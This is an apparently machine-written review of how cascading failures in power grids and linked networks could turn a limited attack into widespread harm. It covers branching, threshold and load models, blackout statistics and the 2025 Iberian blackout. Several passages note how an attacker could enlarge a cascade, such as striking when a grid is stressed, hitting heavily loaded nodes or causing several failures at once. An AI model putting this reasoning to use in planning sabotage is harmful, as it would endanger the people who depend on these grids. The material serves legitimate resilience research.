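# Cascading infrastructure failures as a route from a bounded attack to global harm

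## What a cascade is and how it differs from other ways an attack can grow

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each failure causes others by raising the load on other parts of a system or removing something those parts need. Engineers know cascades best from electric grids. When a transmission line disconnects, its power shifts at once onto neighbouring lines, and a line already near its limit may then disconnect too. On 28 April 2025, a broadly similar series of disconnections left nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal without electricity within seconds, though investigators found no sign of an attack. Failures can spread in comparable ways through supply chains and payment networks, as when a factory stops because it lacks one part, or a bank cannot pay because another bank has not paid it.

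A central security question is whether an attacker with limited means can cause disproportionately large damage. In *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, Dobson argues that this is possible in networked infrastructure, and calls cascading failure "the primary mechanism" by which a limited attack or accident turns into a widespread breakdown. He is referring to loss of service across a grid and the systems that depend on it. Whether such a loss can grow into global harm is a separate question, and the answer depends on what makes the damage grow.

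### Three ways for damage to grow

Resource-scaled harm grows roughly in proportion to the people, money or material the attacker uses. A group with one truck bomb can wreck one building. To wreck ten, it needs about ten trucks and ten drivers, and it risks getting caught each time. Large states can do enormous damage this way, but a small group soon runs out of resources.

Self-replicating harm comes from an agent that makes copies of itself. Someone who releases a contagious virus needs to cause only the first few infections. The cells of each infected person then build more virus, and the outbreak keeps growing as long as each case infects more than one other person on average. A computer worm spreads in the same way, using each infected machine to infect others.

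An attack can grow through a cascade without copying itself, because the cascade draws on stress and dependence already present in the target. If a saboteur disables a power line on a hot afternoon, the next line can be overloaded by current that millions of air conditioners were already drawing. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2020) treats stress as "a necessary condition for cascading to occur" and offers four ways to measure it. These metrics showed that one grid was highly stressed just before a major blackout, especially in the areas where the cascade developed.

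Such stress contributed to the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to around 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Bondank and Chester list an abnormally hot day, high demand, poorly managed vegetation, limited redundancy and ineffective communication among the people running the grid. Nobody had planned that combination. The same strike might therefore black out a region on one afternoon and have almost no effect on a mild night, so an attacker who wants a cascade must either be lucky or know the system's condition well.

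### Amplification and its limits

The accounting is simple:

total damage = direct damage × amplification factor

If an attack directly cuts off 20,000 people and 2 million have lost supply by the time the failures stop, the amplification factor is 100. This factor stays near 1 for purely resource-scaled harm. In a cascade, it depends heavily on the branching ratio, λ, the average number of further failures that one failure causes.

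The factor measures total damage relative to the damage the attacker does directly, so a high factor doesn't necessarily mean great danger. The ceiling, meaning the largest damage a cascade can do in a system, depends on the target. In a grid that serves 50 million people, an attack that directly cuts off 20,000 of them can reach a factor of at most 2,500, and one that directly cuts off 2 million can reach at most 25. In both cases, the worst outcome is that all 50 million lose power.

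That ceiling depends partly on the size of the coupled system, which is the set of parts through which a given kind of failure can pass. Overloads on western North America's grid largely stay there because only a few direct-current links join it to the eastern grid. A failure can also change kind as it spreads. Dobson notes that a blackout can lead to failures in transport, communications and water supply. Each of those systems has its own boundaries, so a cascade that starts in electricity could get past the edge of the grid, but only through some other dependence that crosses that edge.

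The rest of the ceiling comes from repair time. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), drawing on work by Hines and co-workers on blackouts in the United States, protective devices isolate stressed equipment to save it from damage, which tends to set off cascades across the whole grid. The same devices also leave most of the equipment intact, and operators can reconnect an intact line far sooner than they can replace a burnt-out transformer.

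Hines and co-workers also found that the size of a blackout does not correlate with how long it takes to restore power, so we cannot infer how long blackouts last from how far they spread. Their finding is based on records of ordinary faults and weather, and does not cover an attack that destroys slow-to-replace equipment.

### Cascade, common cause and escalation

Many things failing at about the same time do not necessarily make a cascade. Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008), in *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*, use a scheme that Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly had published in 2001, which separates three kinds of failure between infrastructures:

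- In a cascading failure, a failure in one infrastructure causes components of another to fail.
- In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw hits two or more infrastructures at once. A severe storm that brings down power lines and telephone masts is the usual example.
- In an escalating failure, trouble in one infrastructure makes an independent failure in another worse, or slower to repair.

The 2003 blackout included an escalation. Monitoring software had failed, which kept operators from noticing a fault on the power lines in time to confine it. Laprie and colleagues therefore count the software failure among the immediate causes of the blackout, even though it did not cause the line fault itself.

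Real events mix the types, and Laprie and colleagues point out that a common-cause failure can start a cascade. Winter Storm Uri started one in Texas in February 2021. According to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*, the storm disrupted natural gas production, and the failure then spread to gas-fired power stations, the wider Texas grid, water distribution and the petrochemical industry. The cold also froze equipment and drove up demand across the state, so attributing all of the damage to the cascade would overstate the amplification factor.

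If an attack uses one flaw in a widely used program to stop a million computers at once, no computer has affected another, so the event is not yet a cascade, though it may look like one. All of the damage is direct, and the amplification factor is 1 until other systems start to fail because they depend on those computers. The limit on the damage is also different, because it depends on how many computers share the flaw. Those computers may be on every continent, with no grid boundary to contain the damage.

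Some definitions of "cascade" are narrower than the one used so far. Rinaldi and co-workers count only failures that cross from one infrastructure to another, whereas power engineers usually mean a chain of dependent failures among the components of one grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, adds a condition about size. Its definition requires the loss of elements to be uncontrolled and successive, and to lead to a widespread interruption that cannot be kept within an area set by earlier studies. ps-wiki's *Cascading* reproduces this wording, which the US federal energy regulator approved in 2016. A chain that stops after three failures does not qualify. This suits a reliability standard, but a researcher who collected only events that met it would overestimate how far a typical cascade spreads. The broad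 definition, which Dobson also uses, includes chains of any length, within one infrastructure or between several.

### Where cascades fit among extinction risks

Researchers on global catastrophe use the word differently again. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, write the probability that a given risk causes human extinction as

p = c × g × e

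where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe at all, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The growth of an attack belongs to g, and they sort risks at that stage by how the damage reaches global scale.

They call a risk "large" if the damage is already vast before anyone can respond, as with an asteroid strike. "Leverage" risks start small and grow through a few very big steps. For example, a handful of people within a chain of command could start a nuclear war. "Cascading" risks grow through many moderate steps, and the typical example is an epidemic. This class includes terrorists releasing an engineered pandemic.

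Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify attacks on weak points in key global infrastructure as leverage, but a blackout that spreads through hundreds of separate line failures also fits their description of cascading. Their cascading class does not distinguish infrastructure cascades from self-replication.

They drew the lines where they did because they are concerned with when people can step in. A process with many steps, whether infections or tripped power lines, usually offers many chances to do so, but speed can take those chances away. As an example, they cite an analysis of very fast swings in share prices, along with a later study which found that single large orders, not cascades, accounted for most of these "mini flash crashes". This is the accounting problem again, since a steep drop can be nearly all direct damage. They also warn that a cascade can disable the response to it, as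 when the plan for a power cut is stored only on computers.

What a small attacker can achieve depends more on the source of the growth than on the number of steps. A virus carries the instructions for copying itself and gets the material it needs from each person it infects. It can spread through most of humanity, and a few surviving copies can restart the outbreak. A cascade ends when it runs out of parts that are both connected and close to failing. A power line that has tripped cannot trip again until somebody reconnects it, and once the cascade has ended, repairs reduce the damage.

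Vaccines and isolation deprive a pathogen of hosts, while spare capacity, stocks and deliberate breaks between networks remove the stress and dependence that a cascade needs. Researchers can also learn something from past blackouts about how bad a grid failure can get, since the next attack will hit much the same grid. Past epidemics are a weaker guide to the harm from a pathogen that someone has designed to be worse.

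Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) come closer to this division in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*. They list biological, digital and cultural replicators separately from the man-made networks along which failures and infections travel. They also allow for combinations, such as a cyberattack that cascades through critical systems, with a worm adding to its speed and reach. An estimate of the damage from such an attack has to treat the worm's replication and the cascading outages separately, because different things stop them.

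*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts risks by whether the path to harm is linear. Its example of a non-linear path is a minor disruption that brings down a highly optimised supply chain. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks count as linear, because the route from release to injury is direct. The classification of contagion therefore depends heavily on the scheme, since this one groups it with bombs and the other groups it with cascades.

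### How large is "global"?

"Global harm" can mean global reach, which is serious disruption on several continents at once, or global catastrophe, which is stricter and requires mass death on a world scale. A common threshold for global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, now a little over 800 million people. Chin uses a lower threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order worldwide, and an older rule of thumb is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses.

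A failure that spreads across continents counts as global harm only if the harm is also serious. Laprie and colleagues describe how the shutdown of one high-voltage line in Germany in November 2006 led to power failures across western Europe and as far away as Morocco, affecting about ten million customers. Few people would call this a global disaster, even though it reached two continents.

Harm can be measured more finely in money. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, or nearly $14 billion an hour. At the low end of the scale, the National Academies put the cost of the cascading blackouts that hit the United States in the summer of 1996 at about $1.5 billion.

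| Loss | Share of a year's world output | Time the world takes to produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.5 billion (US blackouts of 1996, not adjusted for inflation) | about 0.001% | 7 minutes |
| $10 billion | about 0.01% | 45 minutes |
| $100 billion | about 0.1% | 7 hours |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | 3.7 days |
| $10 trillion | about 8% | 1 month |

A loss of $10 billion is a national disaster in most countries but hardly visible in world output. An attack that caused $100 billion in losses would be extraordinary by any standard, yet that is one-twelfth of 1% of world output. Financial losses do not translate directly into deaths. A failure of water or medical supplies might kill many more people than a trillion dollars of delayed production, at a much lower financial cost.

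For comparing outages there is a plainer unit, the person-day of outage: the number of people affected multiplied by the days they go without service. It joins the two limits on a cascade in one expression:

person-days of outage ≤ people served by the coupled system × days until full repair

The bound usually overstates the total because service comes back in stages. If power returns at a steady rate over two days, the average customer waits one day, so multiplying the number of customers by two days gives twice the true figure. If all 50 million people in the 2003 blackout had waited two full days, the total would have been 100 million person-days, compared with over 8 billion for one day without electricity worldwide.

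The unit also treats a day without power for 50 million people as equal to fifty days for one million, which is its main weakness. Most households can manage a day. Over fifty days, fuel for backup generators runs out, water treatment may stop, and patients who depend on machines or refrigerated medicines are in danger. Two events with the same number of person-days can therefore cause very different numbers of deaths, and the longer one is usually worse.

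## Mathematical models of how large a cascade can grow

The simplest model that links the branching ratio λ to the size of a cascade is a branching process. It begins with one failure, which causes a random number of others. Each of those does the same, independently of the rest, and the process continues in generations until one generation produces no failures. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) traces the model from Francis Galton and Henry Watson's work in Victorian England on how often family lines die out to neutron chain reactions at Los Alamos and a 1970s model of earthquakes, in which one slipping patch of a fault can set off others. The model leaves out wires, voltages and geography, so it describes any particular grid poorly, but it shows clearly how λ affects the size of a cascade.

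### When each failure causes less than one other

One failure causes λ further failures on average. Each of those causes λ more, so the second generation has λ² failures on average, the third λ³, and so on. If λ is below 1, the generations shrink and the total is finite:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The average total number of failures, including the initial one, is 2 at λ = 0.5, 20 at λ = 0.95 and 100 at λ = 0.99. If all failures do equal damage, this total is the amplification factor. Ten initial failures at λ = 0.95 lead to about 200 in all, and twenty lead to about 400. Damage still grows in proportion to the attacker's effort, and the cascade only multiplies it by a constant.

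Individual cascades vary widely in size around the average. Corral and Font-Clos calculate the distribution of cascade sizes for a version in which each failure has two chances to cause another. The probability of a cascade of exactly s failures falls roughly as s^(−3/2) up to a characteristic size, and exponentially beyond it. Close to λ = 1, this size is about 1/(1 − λ)², which gives 400 failures at λ = 0.95 and 10,000 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 0.95, the average cascade is 20 failures, but one of a few hundred is possible, though rare. Corral and Font-Clos call the probability of a cascade ten times the characteristic size, or 4,000 failures in this case, "ridiculously small".

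*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) treats real blackouts as cases where λ is below 1 and the outages always die out. The model is useful partly because researchers can estimate λ from a fairly small set of outages and then predict how often much larger totals should occur.

### At the critical point

At λ = 1 the exponential cutoff disappears and cascade sizes follow a pure power law with exponent 3/2. The chance of reaching at least s failures falls as 1/√s, so reaching a size a hundred times larger is only ten times less likely. Every cascade still stops eventually, but in an infinite system the average cascade size is infinite.

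Real systems are finite, and Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018), in *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, work out what difference that makes. They start from a model by Dobson and co-workers with N identical lines, each with a random amount of spare capacity. An initial disturbance adds a little load to every line, enough to overload θ of them on average, and every failure then adds a fixed amount of load to each survivor. When N is large, the number of failures behaves like a branching process. At λ = 1, the probability that at least k lines fail is approximately

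0.8 × θ × √(1 − k/N) / √k

provided that k is large and not too close to N. With 10,000 lines and θ = 1, the chance of losing at least a fifth of them is about 1.6%. An attacker who doubles the initial disturbance doubles that chance to 3.2%, while the number of lines available to fail stays at 10,000.

### When each failure causes more than one other

Above λ = 1, a cascade can keep growing, though it may still die out early by luck. Call the probability of dying out q. A cascade dies out only if all the cascades begun by the failures it causes also die out. If the first failure causes k others, the probability of this is q^k. The number k is itself random, and a Poisson distribution is the usual choice when many parts each have a small chance of failing. Averaging q^k over that distribution gives

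q = exp(λ(q − 1))

One solution is always q = 1, which misled Watson into concluding that every family line dies out. When λ is above 1, the correct solution is a second, smaller one. Substituting q = 0 into the right-hand side, and then repeatedly substituting the result, gives a sequence that converges to it. For λ = 1.2, the sequence begins 0.30, 0.43, 0.51 and converges to 0.686. The first three values are the probabilities that the cascade has ended by the first, second and third generation.

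A single failure therefore takes off about 31% of the time when λ = 1.2. The other 69% of cascades stop after about six failures on average. If an attacker causes five independent failures, the probability that all five cascades die out is 0.686⁵, or about 15%, so at least one takes off about 85% of the time.

In an infinite system, a cascade that takes off never ends. A simple finite version has N parts, and each failed part brings down each other part with probability λ/N. As the cascade grows, more and more of the parts it would bring down have already failed. Suppose a share z of the system fails in the end. A part survives only if none of the zN failed parts brings it down, and for large N the probability of that is exp(−λz). The surviving share is also 1 − z, so

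1 − z = exp(−λz)

This is the previous equation with q = 1 − z. At λ = 1.2, about 31% of the system fails if the cascade does not die out early, whether the attacker causes one initial failure or five.

| λ | Chance that one failure takes off | Chance that at least one of five takes off | Share of the system lost if it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 9% | 39% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 85% | 31% |
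| 1.5 | 58% | 99% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | over 99.9% | 80% |

In this model, an attacker can make a large cascade more likely by causing more initial failures, but the size of that cascade depends on the system's λ. At λ = 1.2, going from one initial failure to five raises the expected loss from about 10% of the system to about 27%, less than a threefold increase. Ten initial failures would start a large cascade 98% of the time, so adding more would barely raise the expected loss. A defender who lowers λ from 1.5 to 1.05 shrinks a large cascade from 58% of the system to 9%, however many initial failures the attacker causes.

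Above λ = 1, past experience may also be a poor guide to how large a cascade can grow. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) shows the branching process for systems of 100,000 and 200,000 nodes. Above this critical point, nearly all cascades are either small or very large. An operator who had seen only small ones could easily mistake them for the full range of sizes.

### What could break this result

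The calculation assumes that λ stays the same however many parts have failed, which is doubtful when the surviving parts take on the load of those that failed. Sloothaak and colleagues also examine a network whose total load is always divided equally among the surviving lines. Once half of the lines have failed, each survivor carries twice its original load, and every further failure adds more load to each survivor than the one before. λ can therefore start below 1 and rise above it partway through a cascade. An attacker who disables enough lines at once could push λ above 1 directly, making a cascade both more likely and larger.

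The model also treats λ as outside the attacker's control. But λ rises when a grid is under stress, so an attacker who can wait may strike when both the probability and the ceiling are higher. Interfering with operators' systems for detecting and isolating faults could also raise λ.

The assumption that failures are independent is another weak point, because five failures in one overstretched area may interact in ways that 0.686⁵ does not capture. The model also counts every failed part equally, although one substation may serve a village and another a city. The other families of models relax these assumptions in different ways.

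### Thresholds

In 2002 Duncan Watts published a model in which a node fails once a large enough fraction of its neighbours has failed. *Local cascades induced global contagion* describes his distinction between "vulnerable" nodes, which fail as soon as one neighbour does, and "stable" nodes, which need more. If the threshold fraction is 0.2, a node with five neighbours is vulnerable because one neighbour is a fifth of the total. A node with six neighbours is stable because it fails only after two neighbours have failed.

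The condition for a large cascade is again that λ exceeds 1. Following a random link leads to a node with k links with a probability proportional to k, and if that node fails it can pass the failure along its k − 1 other links. Only vulnerable nodes fail at this early stage, so

λ = Σ k(k − 1) × v(k) × P(k) / z

where P(k) is the share of nodes with k links, v(k) the probability that such a node is vulnerable, and z the average number of links. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), this allows large cascades when the threshold is below roughly 1/z, and varied thresholds widen the range of conditions in which they occur. Watts called such cascades "global". As *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) explains, the word here means that the cascade takes a fixed share of the network however big the network is, and has nothing to do with continents.

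In this model, additional links give failures more routes but also make each node less sensitive to any one neighbour. Large cascades therefore occur only in a middle range of connectivity, with too few routes below it and too many stable nodes above it. The probability of a large cascade depends mainly on how likely the first failure is to reach the big connected cluster of vulnerable nodes, a result that also appears in models of bank networks. The cascade's size also depends on the stable nodes, many of which fail once the cluster's collapse leaves them with several failed neighbours. In simulations reported in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009), single failures sometimes brought down an entire network of 10,000 nodes, although near the edge of the range this happened only a small percentage of the time. Some of these collapses happened under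 conditions where Watts's theory, which assumes an infinite network, predicts none.

The threshold model also has a clear exception to the rule that attackers can only raise the probability of a large cascade. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that a large enough number of initial failures causes a large cascade whatever the threshold. Stable nodes that would withstand the failure of one neighbour fail when several neighbours fail at once. A well-resourced attacker could therefore cause a cascade in a system where no single failure would spread far. The number of failures needed depends on the thresholds, which are hard to measure for real infrastructure.

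### Load that moves elsewhere

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, model failures that spread through redistributed load. Each pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and the load on a node is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Capacity is limited because it costs money, so they set

capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

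where α is the spare margin, for example 0.2 for 20%. Removing a node sends its traffic along other paths. Any node that now exceeds its capacity fails, the traffic moves again, and this repeats until no node is overloaded.

The size of a cascade depends heavily on how unevenly the load is spread. Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. Losing one random node usually did little, but losing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others when every node could carry 20% more than its normal load. In networks where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of loss caused a cascade, even when nodes had only 5% spare capacity.

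In this model λ varies between nodes, because some failures pass on far more load than others. An attacker who knows which nodes these are can cause cascades of a size that random failures almost never reach, so this knowledge helps more than it does in the branching model. The figures call for some caution because Motter and Lai averaged their attack results over only five trigger nodes per network. They also measured damage by the size of the largest connected cluster, so a town that was cut off but could run on its own power station would count as lost.

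Redistributing load can also make a system safer than a branching process suggests. In *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009), a network withstands cascading breakdown as long as each failure passes on less than a critical load. A simple branching model of the same example gives a positive probability of breakdown however small that load is, provided the elements' tolerance is low enough. Using an average λ can therefore overestimate the risk of breakdown as well as underestimate it.

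### Networks that depend on one another

The larger worry about infrastructure is that failures will spread from one network to another. Branching processes can include this by using a separate ratio for each direction. Suppose each failure in a power grid causes 0.7 further failures in the grid and 0.4 in a communications network, and each communications failure causes 0.7 in its own network and 0.4 in the grid. Either network alone has λ = 0.7, so a cascade ends after about 3.3 failures on average. When the networks are joined, each failure causes 1.1 others in total, so a cascade can keep growing even though it would die out in either network alone. In general, the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios takes the place of λ, as *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* explains.

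Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* the following year, studied a much stronger dependence. They took two random networks and paired every node in one with a node in the other, so that neither can work without its partner. A node must also belong to the largest connected cluster of its own network. The cascade then goes back and forth:

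1. Some nodes in network A fail at random, and their partners in network B fail with them.
2. A breaks into pieces. Nodes outside its largest cluster stop working and take their partners in B down.
3. B loses links, breaks up in turn, and takes down more nodes in A.
4. This continues until the same set of nodes is connected in both networks, or until no large cluster is left.

If a is the average number of links per node, both paired networks collapse once the share of nodes that survive the initial failure falls below 2.4554/a. With five links per node, that happens after a random loss of about 51% of the nodes. A single network of the same kind would keep a large connected cluster until it had lost 80%. At the threshold, the working part of the paired networks drops from about 25% of all nodes to zero, whereas the connected part of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing.

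This is the best-known theoretical argument that interdependence makes infrastructure fragile, but it is often cited for more than it shows. A random loss of half of all nodes is far more damage than a limited attack would cause. A small attack could cause the collapse only if the networks were already close to it, because of earlier damage or because they had few links to begin with. Two paired networks need an average of about 2.45 links per node to hold together at all, compared with 1 for a single network. Pairing is also an extreme assumption, because many real facilities have backup power or can run for a while without communications. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a review that shares its title with the original paper, reports that the abrupt collapse becomes a continuous decline when only a small enough fraction of nodes depend on the other network.

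Even the abrupt collapse can be slow, because near the critical point the cascade goes through a long plateau in which little seems to happen. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (2012) traces this plateau to long branching trees of failures. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, point out that a few resources could stop the cascade during this stage. However, the model counts steps rather than hours, so operators cannot use it to estimate how much time they would have.

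Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, reached a more mixed conclusion about connection, mainly because the links in their model work differently. In their "sandpile" model, grains of load land on nodes at random. A node with k links topples when it holds k grains and sends one grain along each link. A few grains vanish on the way, which keeps the system from filling up. An arriving grain has about a 1/k chance of toppling the node, and a toppling sends out k grains. Each grain therefore leads to one further grain on average, so λ = 1.

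Brummitt and colleagues then joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each, giving each node one link to the other network with probability p. Raising p from 0.001 to about 0.075 reduced by about 70% the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network, because the other network absorbed some of the load. At higher values of p the chance rose again, since load could return more easily and cascades from the other network could spill over. The largest cascades across both networks combined also grew as p increased, mainly because the new links added capacity, and therefore load, to the system. When the researchers rewired existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades did not grow significantly.

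In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a link makes one network depend on another, so more links mean more ways to fail. Brummitt and colleagues' model also lets a network shed load through its links, and a moderate number of them helps. Real connections can have both effects. A power line between two countries lets each support the other in a shortage, but it also couples their grids. Brummitt and colleagues' result supports having some connection, but their best value of p cannot serve as a target for real grids. With networks of unequal capacity, for instance, the weaker one did best at p of about 0.05 and the stronger one at about 0.3, so their owners would disagree about how many links to build.

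### Why a few blackouts are so large

Blackout records contain more very large events than an exponential distribution would predict. Theorists disagree about why, and the explanation affects what an attacker could achieve.

One explanation is self-organised criticality, the idea that a system drives itself to the critical point and stays there. In the version for power grids, demand grows slowly and uses up spare capacity until failures begin to spread. Blackouts then prompt upgrades that restore some spare capacity, and growing demand uses it up again. If this keeps a grid near λ = 1, cascade sizes follow a power law. A small attack would then always have some chance of causing a very large blackout, and preventing small blackouts might let the stress for a large one build up, much as putting out every small forest fire leaves more fuel for the next.

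Simulated grids produce approximate power laws under some rules, and their sequences of blackouts resemble those of sandpile models. But Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart object in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) that this resemblance is indirect and does not identify a mechanism. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* likewise says it is unclear how grids would organise themselves. Janicka, Sloothaak and Vlasiou conclude in *Scale-Free Cascading Failures* (2024) that there is not enough statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves.

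The exponent is also a problem. In a branching process at λ = 1, the probability of exceeding size x falls as x^(−0.5), which makes the average size infinite. Nesti and colleagues cite newer statistical work on the largest US blackouts that points to a finite average, which would require the tail to fall faster than x^(−1). The comparison is not exact, because the branching exponent describes the number of failed components while the blackout data count customers, and the two need not have the same distribution.

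Nesti and colleagues propose that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do, with a few cities vastly larger than the rest. In their model, each node is a city whose demand is proportional to its population, and power stations across the whole grid jointly supply that demand. When enough lines fail, the grid splits into islands. The island with the largest city is cut off from some of the power stations that supplied it, and must cut demand.

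Nesti and colleagues give the example of a six-node grid in which one city accounts for all the demand and the lines run at 90% of their emergency limits. The failure of one line leads to several others and cuts off two nodes. Each had been supplying 15% of the city's demand, so the city loses 30%. If the city were ten times larger, the same few line failures would leave ten times as many people without power, so a large blackout does not require a long chain of failures.

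In simulations by Nesti and colleagues, grids with heavy-tailed city sizes produced heavy-tailed blackout sizes, and grids with more even city sizes did not. In their model of the German transmission grid, 98% of blackouts involved a single disconnection at a moderate level of loading, and 90% did at a high level, whereas a critical branching process would predict many small steps. However, the German simulations did not reproduce the heavy tail. Nesti and colleagues attribute this to the network's small size, at fewer than 600 nodes, and its fixed set of cities. Janicka and colleagues later proved a more general version of the result for every connected network without duplicate lines, provided that the cascade splits the network.

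The city-size account is the stronger explanation of how many customers a blackout affects. It starts from how power flows, it gives a finite average blackout size, and the tails of US city and blackout sizes are very similar. It doesn't rule out self-organisation, because slow growth in demand may determine how often a grid splits, while city sizes determine how many people are affected when it does. The two accounts lead to different practical advice. In the city-size account, upgrading the network makes large blackouts somewhat rarer but doesn't change the shape of the tail, so Nesti and colleagues suggest that local generation and storage, which help people get through a blackout, may be a better investment.

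Under either explanation, the power law must stop at the largest blackout the grid can have, so nobody can extrapolate it from national blackouts to a global one.

### What survives when the physics is realistic

Electricity divides among all available routes according to the electrical properties of the lines, rather than following the shortest path. The next line to trip may therefore be far from the last one, with no failed line in between. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) shows that even Motter and Lai's simpler rule can produce such jumps, using an example in which every line had a 50% margin. Models in which failures spread only between neighbours therefore do not reliably predict where a power failure will go next.

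Simple models are more reliable for broad comparisons between networks. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* tested five network structures with both Watts's threshold rule and a model of power flow based on the Polish grid. Both models ranked the structures in nearly the same order, with the grid-like and lattice structures among the most vulnerable to random failures. But the power-flow model showed larger differences between structures, and the transition from small to large damage differed between the two models. A designer might use a simple model to compare layouts, but it does not reliably predict how suddenly a network would collapse.

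The distribution of cascade sizes is even more sensitive to modelling assumptions. Valdez and colleagues compare models that approximate power flow in similar ways but differ in how they remove overloaded lines. Models that remove one line at a time, recalculating the flows after each removal, produce an approximate power law, whereas those that remove all overloaded lines at once produce cascades that are either small or very large. Neither rule is exactly right, because real protective devices act at different speeds. An estimate of the chance of an extreme blackout may therefore depend as much on the choice of rule as on the grid.

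The effect of loading is more robust. In Nesti and colleagues' model, running lines closer to their limits creates more ways for a large blackout to happen, with new ones appearing abruptly at particular levels of loading. The link they found between city sizes and blackout sizes also held when they replaced the usual linear approximation with the more exact equations for alternating current, although they could extend the model only partly.

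Valdez and colleagues stress that such models show possible mechanisms and do not precisely predict how a particular system will behave. The models described here leave out repair crews, spare parts and fuel supplies, so evidence on how long outages last has to come from actual blackouts.

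## Case reports and statistics of large blackouts

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to about 55 million people and was the largest in Europe since Italy's in 2003. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators spent most of a year reconstructing the sequence of events. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, published the results in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The report covers what the models leave out, including what stopped the cascade and how operators restarted the grid.

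### Rising voltage in Spain

In most of the models described above, failures spread because surviving parts have to carry more load. The Iberian cascade instead spread through rising voltage, which had never before caused a major blackout in Europe.

The mechanism depends on reactive power, which in an alternating-current grid flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of other equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Transmission lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so each area needs its own means of controlling voltage. Bialek (2026) points out in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that few of the conventional power stations that could control voltage were in south-west Spain, where most of the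 wind and solar plants were.

About half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid began to oscillate. The first oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. Investigators traced it to the control electronics of a renewable plant. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22 and followed a known pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators in Spain and France damped both by reconnecting lines, reducing exports to France and switching the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant flow.

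The oscillations stopped, but many Spanish lines carried less power afterward, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 the voltage on the 400 kV network was still below 420 kV, within Spain's limit of 435 kV, but the grid collapsed less than 90 seconds later.

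| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller units totalling 208 MW disconnect or cut output, and net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in southern Spain disconnects because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants connected at two substations disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
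| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and then France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the Iberian grid collapses completely |

Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, it immediately stopped absorbing reactive power and nearby lines carried less power, both of which raised the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes how each loss of generation raised the voltage at the protective relays of neighbouring plants, causing those plants to disconnect too. Many of those relays were set badly. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at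 least ten disconnections did not comply with the rules.

Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the demand on the two mainland grids. The combined loss was about 89 times the 355 MW lost at the first transformer and about 13 times the roughly 2.5 GW lost by 12:33:18. Neither ratio is a definitive amplification factor, because voltages were already rising before the transformer disconnected.

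### Why the defences failed

Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers when a shortage of generation makes the grid's frequency fall. It worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Bialek explains that the load shedding made the overvoltage worse, because it removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Later analysis found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

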